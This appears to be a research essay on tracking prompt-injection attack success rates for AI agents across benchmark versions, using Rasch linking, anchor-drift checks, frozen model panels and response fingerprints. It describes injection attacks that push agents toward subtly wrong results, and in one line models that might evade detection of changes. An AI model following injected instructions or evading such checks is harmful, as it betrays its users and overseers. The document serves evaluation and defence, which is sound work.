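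ASRs on the older injection benchmarks have fallen sharply. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o had an ASR of 47.7% on the original leaderboard, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had 7.3%. In 2026, *On Task, Off Track* found 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with fixed attacker goals. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol is 4.7 logits. But those two measurements are not strictly comparable, because they come from different teams and *On Task, Off Track* counted only cases where the agent reached the injected text.

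InjecAgent was already easy for some models in 2024, when Claude-2 had an ASR of 3.4% even with the stronger attack wording. In Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison, ten models withstood all their InjecAgent cases, a total of 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the models' average ASR is below about 0.6%.

The newer models are still vulnerable to other attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR on AgentDojo rose from 0.8% to 13.7% when attackers tried to make it produce an incorrect result close to the user's own task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack in the collection but not an automated search for new ones. Both results could mean that developers trained their models on public attacks, or that the new attacks were stronger. *On Task, Off Track* did not test GPT-4o, so its results can't show how hard the near-target attacks would have been for an older model.

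### Three reasons for a falling ASR

An ASR can fall because systems have become more resistant in general, because developers have trained them on the benchmark's attacks, or because the benchmark or its software has changed. In the Rasch model, the chance of withstanding an attack depends only on θ − b. Raising a system's θ by 2 therefore has the same effect on its results against the public attacks as lowering those attacks' b by 2.

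*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in capability tests, where scores mix ability with memorised test items. It explicitly leaves safety evaluation and red-teaming out of its framework. Attacks differ from exam questions because a model that has learned to recognise a published attack is safer against anyone who copies it. However, it is a mistake to treat the model's result on that attack as evidence about attacks that nobody has published yet.

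Fresh attacks can separate the explanations if they match the old ones in attacker goals, wording style and difficulty. Evaluators can check the match by running both sets on an older system, ideally one whose training ended before the public attacks appeared. Suppose such a system had an ASR of 50% when the benchmark came out, and a new system has 12% on today's version, a gain of 2 logits. Running both systems on both sets today would give different results under each explanation:

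| Explanation | Old system, public attacks | Old system, fresh attacks | New system, public attacks | New system, fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system is more resistant in general | 50% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Developer trained it on the public attacks | 50% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Benchmark or software became easier | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If half the gain is general and half comes from training on the public attacks, the new system's ASR on the fresh attacks is 27%. About 105 independent attacks in each set give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 27%. Well-defended systems require more attacks because the differences are smaller. Detecting a difference such as 2% versus 4% takes about 1,140 in each set.

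If developers train on many variations of the public attacks, the new system may also withstand matched attacks, which are new but in the same style, and still be vulnerable to other styles. Evaluators would need several sets of attacks, each less similar to the published ones than the last, to see how far the resistance extends.

### When the benchmark changes

A new version of a benchmark can easily change a system's ASR even when the system's behaviour is unchanged. AgentDojo originally had 629 attack pairings, and 320 were added later. If a system had an ASR of 10% on the original pairings and 2% on the added ones, its overall ASR would fall from 10% to 7.3%.

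Different software can have a larger effect. If AgentDojo results from the original leaderboard and from Inspect were mistaken for measurements at two points in time, GPT-4o would seem to have gained 0.7 logits of resistance and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have lost 0.2. A single correction to the scale can't remove both changes.

Even repairing a benchmark can change how it ranks models. Truong and colleagues report that removing the 8.8% of questions flagged as faulty in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven models. Results from the repaired copy of AgentDojo therefore need their own version label.

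School testers handle such changes with a *bridge study*, which Haertel describes as running the old and new procedures at the same time, usually with a smaller sample for the old one. When NAEP revised its long-term tests in 2004, the two versions gave results only a few points apart, and NAEP kept its trend lines. An AI developer that replaces an injection test because its newest model withstands nearly every attack could likewise run several of its models on both tests. A single model would not be enough, because the new test may stretch the scale as well as shift it, as METR's did.

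### One drifted anchor

The worked example from linking theory has three anchors, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on scale A and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 on scale B. Mean/sigma linking, which matches the means and standard deviations of the two sets of difficulties, places a system with a resistance of 1.5 on B at 0.5 on A.

Now suppose the third anchor is a public attack. Team A calibrated it when it was new, but the systems that team B tested had been trained to withstand it, so its difficulty on B comes out as 0.5 instead of 2.5. The standard deviation on B falls from 1.63 to 0.94, and the mean falls from 0.5 to −0.17. The link becomes

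θ_A = 0.87 θ_B + 0.14

and the system at 1.5 on B now lands at 1.44 on A. On an attack with a = 1 and b = 0, its predicted ASR falls from 38% to 19%, although nothing about the system or that attack has changed. Every system on B above about −1.1 gets a higher resistance on A than it should, including any that never trained on the third attack.

A longer anchor set reduces the effect of one bad item. If 20 anchors link two Rasch scales and one drifts by 2 logits, the shift k is wrong by only 0.1 logits. But developers who train on public attacks probably train on many at once. If half the anchors drift by 2 logits, k is wrong by a full logit, and a true ASR of 10% would be predicted as 4%.

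### Finding drifted anchors

Analysts usually start with a *displacement plot*. They convert each anchor's difficulty from B to A, subtract its original difficulty on A, and plot the differences. The distorted link in the three-anchor example gives these values:

| Anchor | Difficulty on A | Converted from B | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.15 |
| Second | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
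| Third, drifted | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.42 |

The second anchor looks the worst, although it hasn't changed, because the drifted anchor has pulled the link towards itself.

A *robust z* reduces this problem because it relies on the median, which one extreme value barely affects. For Rasch scales, the analyst takes each anchor's difference in difficulty, d = b_B − b_A, and calculates

z = (d − median of d) / (0.74 × interquartile range of d)

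The factor 0.74 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the differences follow a bell curve. Suppose nine anchors have differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and −1.7. The median is 0.3 and the interquartile range is 0.2, so the last anchor has z = −13.5 and the others are all within ±1.4. A common rule is to flag values beyond ±1.645, which here flags only the last anchor. Leaving it in would change the estimated shift by 0.22 logits.

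With only 30 systems in each calibration, the differences are much noisier than this. If the systems withstand an anchor half the time, its estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.5 logits, and a drift of less than 1 logit is hard to distinguish from chance. If they withstand it 90% of the time, that limit rises to about 1.7 logits. The median is also misleading when most anchors have drifted. If developers have trained their systems on six of the nine attacks, the other three will look like the outliers.

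DIF tests can compare old and new generations of models directly:

logit P(withstands) = θ_system − b_item + γ_item × (new generation)

A positive γ means that newer systems withstand the attack more often than older systems of equal resistance. This test needs some old and new systems with similar θ, which may not exist if every new system is far more resistant. It also needs unaffected attacks from which to estimate θ. If training has made all the public attacks equally easier to withstand, the whole change appears in θ, and every γ comes out near zero. The anchor selection for MultiJail failed in a similar way when most of the DIF went in one direction. No statistic calculated from the public attacks alone can rule out this kind of drift.

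### Keeping a fixed reference

In the three-anchor example, dropping the drifted anchor leaves two that give the original link, with m = 0.5 and k = −0.25. But with only two anchors, the analyst can no longer check the result. Automatic removal also discards good anchors, since the ±1.645 rule flags about two of every 20 sound ones by chance. And an analyst who drops every attack that newer models withstand may throw away evidence of real progress against that kind of attack.

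A gentler option is to treat a drifted anchor as a new item. It no longer links the rounds, but it still helps measure systems in the latest one. NAEP did this in 1994 with three of its 195 long-term reading questions. PISA gives a question separate parameters in a country and language where it fits badly, and drops it there if the misfit is extreme. However, PISA requires at least 250 responses from a group to judge a question's fit, so a new generation of 15 agents would be far too small.

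Secret anchors prevent direct training on the test, but their supply shrinks over time. NAEP released about half its questions after the first rounds in reading and mathematics and never reused them. Haertel names the shrinking pool of old, secure questions as one of the main reasons for NAEP's redesign in the 1980s. Secrecy is even weaker with agents, because the evaluator has to send each secret attack to the developer's servers to test a hosted model. Secret attacks can also drift without leaking if developers train on similar ones. Outsiders can't check secret attacks for faults.

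Evaluators therefore need to replace secret anchors gradually. The study of the NAEP anomaly recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Similarly, evaluators could run new anchor attacks alongside the old ones for two rounds, which would show whether the new attacks' difficulty is steady before evaluators rely on them for the scale.

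An evaluator can measure changes in the benchmark with a frozen panel of open-weight systems. The evaluator saves each system's weights, scaffold, prompts and software, and runs the same systems on every new version of the benchmark. Their resistance can't have changed, so any lasting change in their ASRs comes from the benchmark. The move to Inspect affected GPT-4o and Claude unevenly, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits. If version changes affect systems as unevenly as that, a panel of ten estimates the average shift with a standard error of 0.19 logits.

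A panel becomes less useful as it ages. Suppose all ten systems have a resistance of −1 and a new attack has a difficulty of 3. Each system withstands the attack less than 2% of the time, so if each is run once, there is an 83% chance that all ten fail. Evaluators could then tell only that the attack is strong, not how strong. They can add stronger systems every year and run them alongside the old ones, but their developers may already have trained them on the public attacks. A change in the software may also affect an open-weight panel differently from closed models.

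At some point it is better to start a new scale. NAEP did so in the early 1990s, when it rewrote its main mathematics and reading tests. It later stopped its long-term science test because the content was seriously out of date and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements. A scale built from attacks on agents that call a few text-based tools could likewise need replacing once most agents operate a whole computer.

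### Changes behind a hosted interface

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that its behaviour may change when a service compresses the weights, switches the software that runs them or routes requests to a different provider.

Such changes can bias a link through common systems. Suppose ten systems link two Rasch-scaled benchmarks, and three of them are hosted models that became 1 logit more resistant between the two tests. The average resistance on the second benchmark is 0.3 logits too high, so the shift k is 0.3 logits too low. The analyst could avoid this by running both benchmarks in the same week, in mixed order.

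Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways to detect a changed model. The first compares the model's θ from a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This method distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 chat models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had nearly equal abilities but still differed on a median of 1,052 individual items. The second method, a *response fingerprint*, uses those differences. The researchers collected new answers to 500 chosen items from 16 hosted services and matched each set to the most similar stored answers. This identified 13 of the 14 distinct models.

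A matching fingerprint shows that a model still behaves the same way, which is what a link requires, but it can't prove that the weights are the same. The researchers also didn't test models trained to evade detection.

The fingerprint needs some adjustments for agents. If an agent has a 50% chance of withstanding an attack, two runs of that attack will give different results half the time, compared with 18% of the time if the chance is 90% and 2% if it is 99%. Items with nearly certain results therefore make the best fingerprint. But a well-defended agent withstands nearly all attacks almost every time, and so would an equally well-defended replacement, so attack items would rarely distinguish the two. Evaluators should also include ordinary tasks, some that the agent reliably completes and some that it reliably fails, and run the fingerprint before and after each benchmark.
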